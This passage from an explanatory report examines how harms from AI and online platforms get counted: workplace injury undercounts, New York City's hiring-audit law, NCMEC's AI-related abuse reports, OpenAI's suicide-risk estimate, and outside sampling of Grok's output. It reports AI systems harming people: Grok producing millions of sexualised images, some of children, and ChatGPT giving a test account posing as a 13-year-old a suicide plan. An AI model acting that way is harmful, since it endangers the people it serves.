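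That correction works only if victims who went to the police are no more willing to answer honestly than the others. If all 15 of them answer honestly and only half of the other 60 do, the survey finds 45 victims and both methods give 180. Even if every victim answered honestly, the interval would be wide for a city of this size, from about 180 to 390, so a national study would be more useful.

Comparing overlapping lists works better for AI harms that are recorded even when the victim doesn't complain. The same robotaxi injury, for example, could appear in police crash reports, operators' filings and hospital records. Researchers have also used overlapping records to look for workplace injuries that employers left out. The method would do little to reveal job applicants wrongly rejected by software, because they have no reason to contact anyone and would not know what to tell a survey.

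Even for sexual deepfakes, the five lists would miss some cases. A teacher or platform moderator may find an image the victim doesn't know about, which could put her case on a list. But if the image stays on one boy's phone, none of the five lists can include her case.

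## How much harm at work do employers leave out?

Researchers have compared the official survey of employers' injury records with insurance claims in seven American states. In most of them, the survey missed roughly a third or more of the serious cases. Nobody has made the same comparison for harms from AI at work. In hiring, the employer often decides whether there is anything to disclose.

### How an injury becomes a statistic

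The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, requires most employers with more than ten workers to keep a log of injuries and illnesses. A case belongs in the log if it leads to time off, restricted duties, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects the figures in these logs from a sample of workplaces and uses them to estimate state and national totals. An injury that a supervisor never enters in the log is therefore missing from the national estimate too.

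The Bureau once counted deaths this way. After a 1987 National Academy of Sciences report showed that these estimates missed half of acute work-related deaths, the Bureau built a census of fatal injuries from several sources, some of which don't depend on the employer. Non-fatal injuries have no such census, but researchers have checked the survey against records from workers' compensation, the insurance that covers medical bills and part of lost wages.

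### Michigan

Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed*, matched workers in the Bureau's Michigan records for 1999 to 2001 with workers who had compensation claims. Social security numbers were missing from 90% of the survey records, so they compared names, ages, employers and injury dates. They then checked the results by hand for problems such as a worker listed as Robert in one set of records and Bob in the other. They counted doubtful matches as matches, which makes the undercount look smaller.

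The table gives yearly averages for cases that kept someone off work for more than seven days.

| | In compensation claims | Not in claims |
|---|---|---|
| In the Bureau's survey | 13,685 | 17,115 |
| Not in the survey | 48,579 | 15,654 (estimated) |

The two sources together list 79,379 cases. The survey includes 30,800 of them, so it missed 61%. Adding an estimate of the cases that neither source lists raises the total to 95,033 and the share missed to 68%.

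The 15,654 is the least certain number in the table. The two-list formula, applied directly to the totals, gives

> (30,800 × 62,264) ÷ 13,685 ≈ 140,000

cases instead of 95,033. Rosenman and colleagues applied it separately to each combination of facility and type of injury, then added the results. That guards against mixing workplaces with very different reporting habits. But it probably also shrinks the estimate, because a facility whose cases all appear on one list adds few or no missing cases to the sum.

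The Michigan study's best-known estimate is that the state had 869,034 work injuries and illnesses a year, three times the official 281,567. This estimate divides the official figure for all injuries by the share of long absences that the official survey captured. Earlier checks of employers' records had found that lost-time cases went unrecorded two to three times as often as cases in general. If that was also true in Michigan, 869,034 is too high. A cruder comparison of company totals across five databases gave 386,402, which is probably too low because it assumed that cases from the same company in different databases involved the same people.

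### Six more states

Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, repeated the exercise in six states with records from 1998 to 2001. They counted cases that kept someone off work for more than three days, or more than seven in New Mexico. They treated two records as the same injury if eight items agreed, including the employer, the date and the worker's last name. This rule found at least 90% of the matches, and a computer program and two coders identified the rest.

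Boden and Ozonoff expected the lists to depend on each other. The same person may fill in the survey and file the claims, and an injury that the worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely reach either. Nobody can measure this dependence from two lists alone, so they recalculated their results for several possible strengths. An odds ratio of 1 means that the lists are independent. At 3, the odds that a case is in the claims are three times as high for cases in the survey as for cases missing from it. In the simple formula, the estimate of cases on neither list grows in proportion to the odds ratio, so at 3, Wisconsin's 23,778 would become about 71,000. The table shows their estimates of the share of cases each source contains, adjusted for the worker's age, industry, injury and other characteristics.

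| State | Survey, odds ratio 1 | Survey, 3 | Survey, 5 | Claims, odds ratio 1 | Claims, 3 | Claims, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 55% | 53% | 52% | 93% | 88% | 84% |
| West Virginia | 76% | 73% | 71% | 91% | 88% | 85% |
| Oregon | 56% | 49% | 45% | 77% | 67% | 61% |
| Wisconsin | 65% | 58% | 53% | 75% | 67% | 61% |
| New Mexico | 51% | 43% | 37% | 67% | 53% | 45% |
| Minnesota | 68% | 58% | 53% | 65% | 57% | 52% |

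Washington's survey figure barely changes because the claims include nearly every case, so few could be missing from both lists. New Mexico's falls from 51% to 37%, which raises the survey's multiplier from 2.0 to 2.7. The assumption about dependence matters most where both lists are incomplete, which is also where people most need an estimate.

Outside evidence gives only a rough idea of which column is most accurate. A 2002 population survey in Oregon suggested that 61% of injuries led to a claim, which equals the estimate for an odds ratio of 5. A similar survey in Washington found that 52% of injured workers had filed, far below the table's lowest estimate for that state, 84%. Both surveys are imperfect comparisons because they also counted injuries without lost time, which workers are less likely to claim for.

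Michigan's survey share of 32% is well below the lowest independent-lists figure in these states. Part of the gap may come from how the two studies handled companies with several sites. If the Bureau samples two of a restaurant chain's ten branches, claims from the other eight look like injuries the survey missed, although the Bureau never surveyed those branches. Boden and Ozonoff corrected for this using each firm's employment figures. Rosenman and colleagues relied on company names, addresses and tax numbers, which in Boden and Ozonoff's view were not enough to tell branches apart. If Boden and Ozonoff are right, Michigan's 61% is too high, even though it involves no assumption about dependence.

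Laws unrelated to safety also affect what employers log. Boden found in earlier work that making compensation claims harder to file reduced reports of lost-time injuries to the Bureau by 10%. Some employers wrongly assume that they should log only injuries that qualify for compensation. A worker loses money if a claim goes missing but not if a log entry does, and so has no reason to check the log.

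### Asking the workers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics began its own research in 2009 and, according to its *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Data Quality Research*, confirmed an undercount but could not settle its size or leading cause. In Washington State, researchers found that the survey captured around 70% of eligible compensation claims, while Boden and Ozonoff's counts imply about 52%. The two estimates cover different years and may use different rules for matching records, which the Bureau says can change the results dramatically. Interviews with employers revealed confusion about what to record. The Bureau also concluded that combining several sources nationally, as it does for deaths, wasn't feasible. Michigan has combined sources for four types of injury, including burns, by adding hospital, emergency department and other records. The Bureau's survey captured between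 37% and 48% of those cases, depending on the injury.

In 2017 and 2018 the Bureau tried asking workers directly, in a telephone survey that Yu and Monaco (2020) describe in *Overview of the Results of the Household Survey*. Interviewers asked 4,133 eligible people whether they had had any job-related injury or illness in the last 12 months, and 339 said yes. The interviewers then read examples to everyone else, and another 417 said yes. As in the research on sexual violence, giving people specific examples more than doubled the number of cases.

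The trial didn't produce a usable rate. Two of the Bureau's coders read the 756 descriptions and agreed that 145 met OSHA's definition, equal to 3.5% of the people interviewed. They disagreed about roughly 180 more, or 24% of the descriptions. Counting all of those would raise the rate to about 7.9%, and many other descriptions were too vague to classify. The response rate was 14.4%, and 17% of those who reported an injury or illness hung up early, compared with 5% of the rest. Yu and Monaco declined to publish weighted estimates. They also doubt that even a better questionnaire would give rates directly comparable with employers' figures, because workers can describe what happened to them but rarely know the recording rules.

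### Injuries under software that sets the pace

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, monitor or judge work. If a warehouse worker strains her shoulder after software raises the required picking rate, her employer should record the strain in its injury log. But OSHA's forms have no field for whether software set the pace, so even a perfect log wouldn't give a count of injuries from algorithmic management.

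Researchers can compare workplaces instead. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran (2025) compared injury records from Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40% lower at the robotic sites, and less severe ones about 77% higher. Robots may have taken over the heavy lifting and long walks, while the remaining workers repeated the same movements faster. The records come from the employer, so the comparison is reliable only if both kinds of site recorded a similar share of their injuries. It also can't separate the effects of the robots from those of the targets that came with them.

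Worker surveys give far higher figures. In 2023 researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, and 41% said they had been injured on the job there. Amazon's logs show roughly six or seven recorded injuries per 100 full-time workers a year. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey covered each person's whole time at Amazon and let workers decide what counted as an injury. In the Bureau's household trial, coders confirmed only 19% of the reported cases as recordable. If the same share applied here, about 8% of the workers would have had a recordable injury, which would be consistent with the logs. If 60% were recordable, which is possible in heavy warehouse work, the figure would be 25% and the logs would look incomplete. The survey alone isn't enough to tell which share is closer.

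In 2025 the OECD published a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one tool that automated some of a manager's work, compared with 40% in Japan. Among managers whose firms used such tools, 27% were concerned that the tools did not protect workers' health adequately. This figure measures managers' concerns, so it can't be compared with the share of workers who were injured.

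Surveys of employers and surveys of workers can disagree even about how many people are exposed. In mid-2025 just under 10% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, while 40% of employees told Gallup that they used it at work at least a few times a year. The questions differ, and some staff use chatbots without telling anyone, but much of the gap could arise because the share of firms counts a small firm the same as a large one. If 90 firms had 5 workers each and 10 firms had 500 each, and only the large ones used AI, then 10% of firms would use it but 92% of workers would work for one that did. An analyst who multiplied a harm rate per worker by the share of firms would underestimate the harm ninefold.

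A valid comparison would survey workers and managers at the same sites about the same period and check the injury log. Government data on AI use may at least improve. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce and business practices. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in late August 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

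### New York City's audit law

Lawmakers have tried hardest to make employers disclose what their hiring software does. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

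According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must pay an independent auditor for an annual bias audit, publish a summary on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

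The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. If software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, or show how many qualified people the software turned down.

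*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the largest check of whether employers obey the law. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

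That 5% is not a compliance rate. The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice:

- The employer uses no such tool.
- It has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its software falls outside the definition.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit and is holding it back.
- It sends notices to applicants privately.
- It has posted the documents somewhere that investigators didn't find.

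They call the result "null compliance", meaning outsiders can't tell whether an employer broke the law or had nothing to disclose. Compliance was 100% if only the 14 employers with audits used covered tools, 26% if a fifth of the 267 employers did (about 53), and 5% if all of them did. The number of employers the law covers is an exposure figure that only the employers know.

A company that lets a software score outweigh everything else must publish an audit, but a company that uses the same software and gives the score the same weight as an interview does not have to. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them. Reid Skibell, a lawyer, told Law360 that employers can "sort of unilaterally opt out".

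Some audits are missing because employers avoid using AI hiring tools. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. In those cases the law ended applicants' exposure to the tools, but a researcher checking company websites could not distinguish these employers from ones hiding a bad result.

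### Which audits get published

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, have ratios below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a legal reason to withhold an audit, because a low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and the fine for not posting one is at most $547,500 a year.

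Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 get a ratio below 0.8. Half of the 70 with good results publish, but only one of the 30 with bad results does. The public then sees 36 audits, 3% of which show a problem, although 30% of all the audits found one. *Null Compliance* can't prove that employers published selectively in this way. It did identify one employer whose published audit, with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, had disappeared from its website before the study began, but that employer may have stopped using the tool.

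Official enforcement hasn't made up for what employers leave out. The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection for the two years to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Dividing one by 17 gives a detection rate of about 6%, but some of the 17 may not be violations, and the comparison leaves out employers that the department never reviewed.

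The department relied on complaints to find offenders. When auditors tested the process by calling the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Few applicants called in the first place. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports two complaints in two years. Better call routing would help little while applicants don't know they have anything to complain about.

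The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a larger budget and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), and AI is among his priorities. If he finds 40 violations next year, that won't mean employers have become worse. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify people about AI in employment decisions and banned its discriminatory use, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes. Notices could help applicants recognise that software played a part, which most of them cannot do now.

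### What a rejected applicant can't know

Even with a notice, an applicant doesn't see her score, the cut-off, or the other candidates. She can't tell whether a recruiter read her application, or whether she would have got an interview without the software. Burrows, a former chair of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. A survey of rejected applicants would therefore mostly measure what they suspect.

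Paired test applications can detect hiring discrimination even when nobody involved knows it is happening. Researchers write two applications with equivalent qualifications, vary one signal, such as a name associated with Black or white Americans, and send both to the same vacancy. Any systematic difference in replies comes from the employer's process. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 test applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about 2 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names, and about a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts lost to this gap.

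Pairing makes the test more precise because both applications meet the same recruiter and the same competition. For example, researchers send 1,000 pairs:

| Reply | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both applicants hear back | 200 |
| Only the white-named applicant does | 50 |
| Only the Black-named applicant does | 30 |
| Neither does | 720 |

The contact rates are 25% and 23%, and the 2-point difference depends only on the 80 pairs with unequal results. The standard error of the difference is about √80 ÷ 1,000, or 0.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. With two unrelated sets of 1,000 applications, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the interval would include zero.

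The impact ratio here is 23 ÷ 25 = 0.92. A company that discriminated this much would pass the 0.8 test, so a published audit with good ratios is weak evidence that no one lost out. If the company received 50,000 applications a year from Black candidates similar to the invented applicants, a gap of 2 points would mean that 1,000 fewer of them were contacted. No one could identify those 1,000 people, and the company itself might not know it had passed them over. Making this estimate requires the number of real applications, which only the employer or its software supplier has.

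A paired test detects discrimination by the whole process, so it can't distinguish biased software from a biased recruiter. To isolate the software's effect, researchers could test companies before and after they adopt it, and compare the change with that at companies that never do. Suppose the gap grows from 2 points to 5 at the adopters and stays at 2 elsewhere. With 1,000 pairs in each of the four groups, the extra 3 points would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so chance could explain them. With 4,000 pairs in each, the margin would be about 1.8 points. Researchers would also need to know when each company switched, which they could learn from a reliable notice.

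Sending employers paired applications from fictitious candidates wastes recruiters' time, and employers that verify identities or work histories will reject both applications. The method reaches only the early stages of hiring because a fictitious candidate can't attend an interview. It can't test software that manages existing employees.

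## What can be learned from platforms' own figures, and from outside them?

Schools and employers often have no record of a harm because nobody wrote it down. Online platforms store almost everything users do, so they could count cases that no victim reports. But each company also decides what to look for, how sensitive its detection software is, and which totals to publish. Outsiders who see only a total can overestimate or underestimate the number of cases, and the best-documented mistake so far was an overcount.

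### A million mistaken reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. US companies must report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it on their services. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

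About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which scanned images and videos from the public web before training AI models on them. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that its staff had since reviewed the 1,098,047 items it reported and judged 99.6% to be false positives. The company retracted 1,093,671 reports and confirmed 4,376.

Scanners of this kind compute a code for each file and compare it with the codes of known abuse images. A loose matching threshold catches copies that someone has cropped or recoloured, but it also catches more innocent pictures. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recounts that Amazon told Bloomberg it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". Amazon says it scanned billions of files. If it scanned 2 billion, the software wrongly flagged only about 1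 in 1,800, but abuse images were much rarer, at roughly 1 in 460,000, so the errors outnumbered them by 250 to 1. If Amazon had scanned twice as many files at the same threshold, it would have filed about twice as many reports, even with no change in how much abuse material was on the web.

Most of the jump from 2024 to 2025 therefore reflects how much one company, Amazon, scanned and where it set its threshold. NCMEC could not have worked this out from the reports, because Amazon's submissions included neither the file nor its code.

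People have twice misread the number of abuse-image reports that companies marked as involving generative AI. In July 2025 the New York Times reported a flood of AI-generated abuse images, based on 485,000 reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. A press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, traces the confusion to the reporting form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for a newly generated image, a user's text prompt, or an old photograph found in training data. After Bloomberg's article in January 2026, Pfefferkorn and others concluded that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of known images of real victims. Amazon's review showed three months later that this was also wrong.

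The 2024 figure may have the same flaw. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, and Amazon's published review covers only 2025. If the division ticked the AI box on all of them, those reports make up nearly half of the 67,000.

Tipline reports can also rise because the law changes. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes the rise to a 2024 law that required companies to report it. Only about 300 of more than 2,000 registered companies sent any reports in 2025, and five companies sent over three-quarters of the total. As with the colleges that reported no rapes, a company's lack of reports doesn't show that nothing happened on its service.

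### What the other reports contain

Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC received between about 350,000 and 450,000 AI-related reports for 2025, which is still five to seven times the 2024 figure. The count is a range because NCMEC rounds its total, including Amazon's reports, to 1.5 million. NCMEC sorts most of the remaining reports by what happened.

| What the report describes | Reports in 2025 |
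|---|---|
| A user put an abuse file into an AI tool or altered it with one, and the report includes no text prompt | 145,000+ |
| AI played some part, but the report doesn't show how | 133,000+ |
| A user uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate abuse material | 30,000+ |
| A company other than Amazon found abuse material in training data | 12,000+ |
| A user generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
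| Other uses, such as sexual exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |

NCMEC's annual report combines the 145,000, 30,000 and 7,000 into "more than 182,000 reports" of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI abuse material. Only the 7,000, or 4%, clearly involve a finished AI-made image. Many of the 145,000 may be reports of people uploading an existing abuse image to a chatbot, which is a crime against a real child but doesn't necessarily create a new image.

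Companies have also reported AI-generated images and videos without labelling them as such. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them in had labelled just over 11,000. Even if the staff agreed with all the companies' labels, the companies identified only about 7% of these files. The staff's count is probably too low as well, since a generated image can pass for a photograph.

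These files are the better evidence that AI-made abuse material is a large problem. They depict an unknown number of children, and NCMEC knows of just over 275 identified victims from 2023 to 2025. No one can say how far that count falls short, because many of the files may show children who don't exist, or the same child hundreds of times.

### A figure that only OpenAI can produce

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, held the only record, so no helpline, hospital or survey could have counted her case while she was alive.

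OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week.

To get the 0.15% figure, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and searched real traffic for matches. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, and concedes that a search sensitive enough to find a useful share of the real cases will also flag some false ones. It has not published how many conversations the search misses or wrongly flags, how many it examined, or whether it corrected the figure for either error. Outsiders can't check any of this without access to the conversations.

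The Rogan and Gladen formula for correcting survey errors shows how much the missing error rates matter. If the system catches 70% of the real cases and wrongly flags one unaffected user in 1,000, then

> (0.0015 − 0.001) ÷ (0.7 − 0.001) ≈ 0.07%

of users are affected, or about 570,000 people. If it catches only half of the real cases but wrongly flags just one unaffected user in 5,000, the share is 0.26%, or about 2.1 million. Both systems would produce the same 0.15%.

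The share also depends on the period it covers. If the same people had these conversations every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If entirely different people had them each week, it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%. OpenAI has the data to tell which is closer, but it published only the weekly figure.

The 0.15% measures exposure rather than harm, since many of these users may have received a good answer. OpenAI reported bad answers in ordinary use only as a relative change, estimating that an update had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65%. That could mean a fall from 30% to 10.5% or from 3% to about 1%. The clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a published rate would have depended a good deal on judgement.

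In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months or a year. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, according to Chakarian (2026) in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. By September ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, and 0.15% of a billion would be 1.5 million. But that estimate assumes the share stayed the same for a year in which OpenAI changed its models, safeguards and rules for teenagers. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its later measurements might not be comparable with the first.

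OpenAI's rivals have released less. Anthropic has published test results showing how its chatbot, Claude, handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also studied real conversations and found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling chats. Neither result measures the share of users at risk. When OpenAI released its 0.15% figure, Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI had published no equivalent, and in 2026 Mengesha and colleagues were still applying OpenAI's numbers to the whole industry.

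### Two figures for bullying on Instagram

Meta publishes a figure it calls prevalence, which is the share of views that showed content breaking its rules. A view is one occasion when a piece of content appeared on someone's screen, and reviewers check a random sample of them. Prevalence does not measure the share of people who suffered a harm. For the third quarter of 2021, Meta reported that bullying and harassment made up 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram, or five or six in every 10,000.

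That year Meta also surveyed about 238,000 Instagram users about their bad experiences in the previous seven days. The results became public mainly through a lawsuit that a group of US states brought against the company and through Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had worked on the survey as a consultant and testified to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023. According to the states' complaint, 28.3% of users had witnessed bullying on Instagram within the week and 8.1% had been targeted. Béjar testified that about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances there in a week.

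Dividing 28.3% by 0.055% would suggest that Meta had understated bullying about five-hundredfold. But one number is a share of views and the other a share of people, and both could be accurate. Someone who sees 600 posts a week would see an average of 600 × 0.00055 = 0.33 that break the bullying rules. If those posts are scattered at random among users, the share of people who see at least one is

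> 1 − e^(−0.33) ≈ 28%

The figure of 600 is invented. With 2,000 posts a week, the share would be 67%. In reality, bullying is concentrated among certain users, which would lower both results.

We can learn almost nothing about the 8.1% from the views. A cruel comment under a girl's photograph may get ten views while a football clip gets a million, so a harm that ruins one person's week hardly affects the published figure. The bullying may also happen in private messages, or look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know the people involved. Meta's prevalence figure is useful for judging how well the company keeps rule-breaking posts out of people's feeds. The survey is far better for estimating the number of victims, although respondents decided for themselves what counted as bullying.

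A platform could ask about sexual deepfakes in the same way. A sample of 238,000 would make sampling error trivial, but false positives would still be a problem because the harm is so rare. The survey would need follow-up questions, and the company would have to publish the answers without a court case forcing it to.

### Counting Grok's images

Researchers can sometimes count harmful output without the company's help. In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, so anyone able to collect its posts could sample them.

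The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. Software classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to all the images gives an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images. The group also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children.

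With a random sample this large, chance adds very little error. The 95% interval around 65% is about 0.7 points either way, which puts the total between 2.97 million and 3.03 million. Classification errors could do more damage, but not much more, because the images were so common. If the software caught every sexualised image and wrongly flagged a fifth of the others, the true share would be

> (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) ≈ 56%

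or 2.6 million images. The estimate for children is more fragile, since 23,000 out of 4.6 million is 0.5%, which means only about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could move the total to anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. If the software had mistaken one in 400 of the other images for a sexualised child, half of the 23,000 would be errors. For that figure, checking the hundred images by hand is worth more than drawing a bigger sample.

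The New York Times separately estimated that at least 1.8 million of the roughly 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 41%, were sexualised images of women (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, cites a third estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The three estimates are easier to compare as daily rates.

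| Estimate | What it covers | Total | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Sexualised images of women, men and children, 11 days | 3.0 million | 273,000 |
| New York Times | Sexualised images of women, 9 days, a cautious minimum | 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| Estimate cited by Booth | Sexualised images, hourly rate | | 161,000 |

The highest estimate is only 1.7 times the lowest, which is close agreement for this subject. Differences in what the estimates count and which days they cover could explain most of the gap.

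All three share a problem of definition. CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it didn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures Grok generated from a text prompt. The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of sexual deepfakes. An unknown share of the images show no real person, and some users may have asked for pictures of themselves.

It also doesn't show how many people were victims. Researchers could have made a rough estimate from the sample by counting pairs of images that show the same person, using the same logic as capture-recapture. If the 3 million images showed a million different people equally often, a sample of 13,000 sexualised images would contain about 85 such pairs (13,000² ÷ 2 ÷ 1,000,000). If they showed 100,000 people, there would be about 850. But researchers would have to run victims' faces through recognition software,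 which many victims would resent. The estimate would also be too low, because a few celebrities would account for most of the matches.

On 9 January X said that it had restricted image editing to paying users, but non-subscribers could still undress people in photographs, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). X restricted the feature itself on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly still produced such images, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes. The method covers only what Grok posts publicly on X, so if a restriction there sends users to the app, later counts will fall even if the total number of images doesn't.

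Grok's 23,000 images are about twice the 11,000 files that all companies together flagged to NCMEC as AI-generated in three years. This suggests that outside sampling of a single service can find a problem that is hard to see in the companies' own reports. The ratio isn't a reporting rate, because a child in a bikini may not meet the legal definition of abuse material, and most of those 11 days fell in 2026. xAI was one of 12 companies whose reports to the tipline in 2025 mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence took place, although NCMEC says they have since improved.

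### Test accounts and test complaints

Chatbot conversations are private, so researchers can't sample them as they sampled Grok's posts, but they can pose as users and record what happens. CCDH did this with three accounts set up as 13-year-olds. Its report *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* says that ChatGPT produced a suicide plan for one of them within 65 minutes. The test shows that this failure can happen, but three accounts are too few to estimate how often it does.

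Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes a much larger test, which ran from July to September 2026 and used more than 4,000 prompts. Before testing began, three psychiatrists reviewed 390 different mental-health prompts and chose 201 that should lead ChatGPT to mention a crisis line, a professional or another medical resource. After OpenAI launched a teenage version of ChatGPT in August, the chatbot mentioned none of these in response to more than one in four of the 201 prompts. Because the psychiatrists chose the prompts in advance, this is a real failure rate, but only for those prompts. Teenagers may describe a crisis in vaguer terms or over many weeks, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the actual mix of prompts they send. The comparison with the earlier version is also uncertain, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing.

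The same testers checked the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents. They opened more than a dozen accounts with teenagers' ages, linked each to a parent's account, and explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. With 12 accounts and no alerts, the true chance of an alert could be as high as 22%. OpenAI replied that alerts work only after a parent's and a child's accounts have been linked for about three hours, and some of the test accounts had not been linked that long. If only six had been, the chance could be as high as 39%. Common Sense Media stood by its conclusion, and its other results support it. On one account with weeks of history, testers sent 541 prompts that the psychiatrists had judged serious, and the parent got two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure.

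If OpenAI published the number of alerts it sent, readers might mistake it for the number of teenagers in crisis, which these tests suggest is far higher. The number of alerts would also leave out every teenager whose parents had not linked an account, and it would rise whenever OpenAI made the alerts more sensitive.

Researchers can also test how platforms respond to complaints. In 2024 a team led by Li Qiwei at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X from its own accounts. The team reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within about a day, and none of the others within three weeks. The sample is small, but 25 failures in a row would be very unlikely if X usually acted on complaints of non-consensual nudity.

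The result also shows how removal counts can hide deepfakes. A victim who learns that copyright claims work will file one, and a company that counts removals by category will record the deepfake of her as a copyright case. A transparency report based on removals in this experiment would have shown 25 copyright violations and no non-consensual images, although all 50 pictures were of the same kind. Since May 2026 a US law, the Take It Down Act, has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, so repeating the experiment would show whether complaints about non-consensual images now work.

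Test accounts and test complaints measure how a company responds to a case, which is one factor in how many people are harmed. They can't show how many cases there are. Multiplying a test's failure rate by OpenAI's 0.15% would mix invented conversations with real ones.

### Donated conversations and legal access

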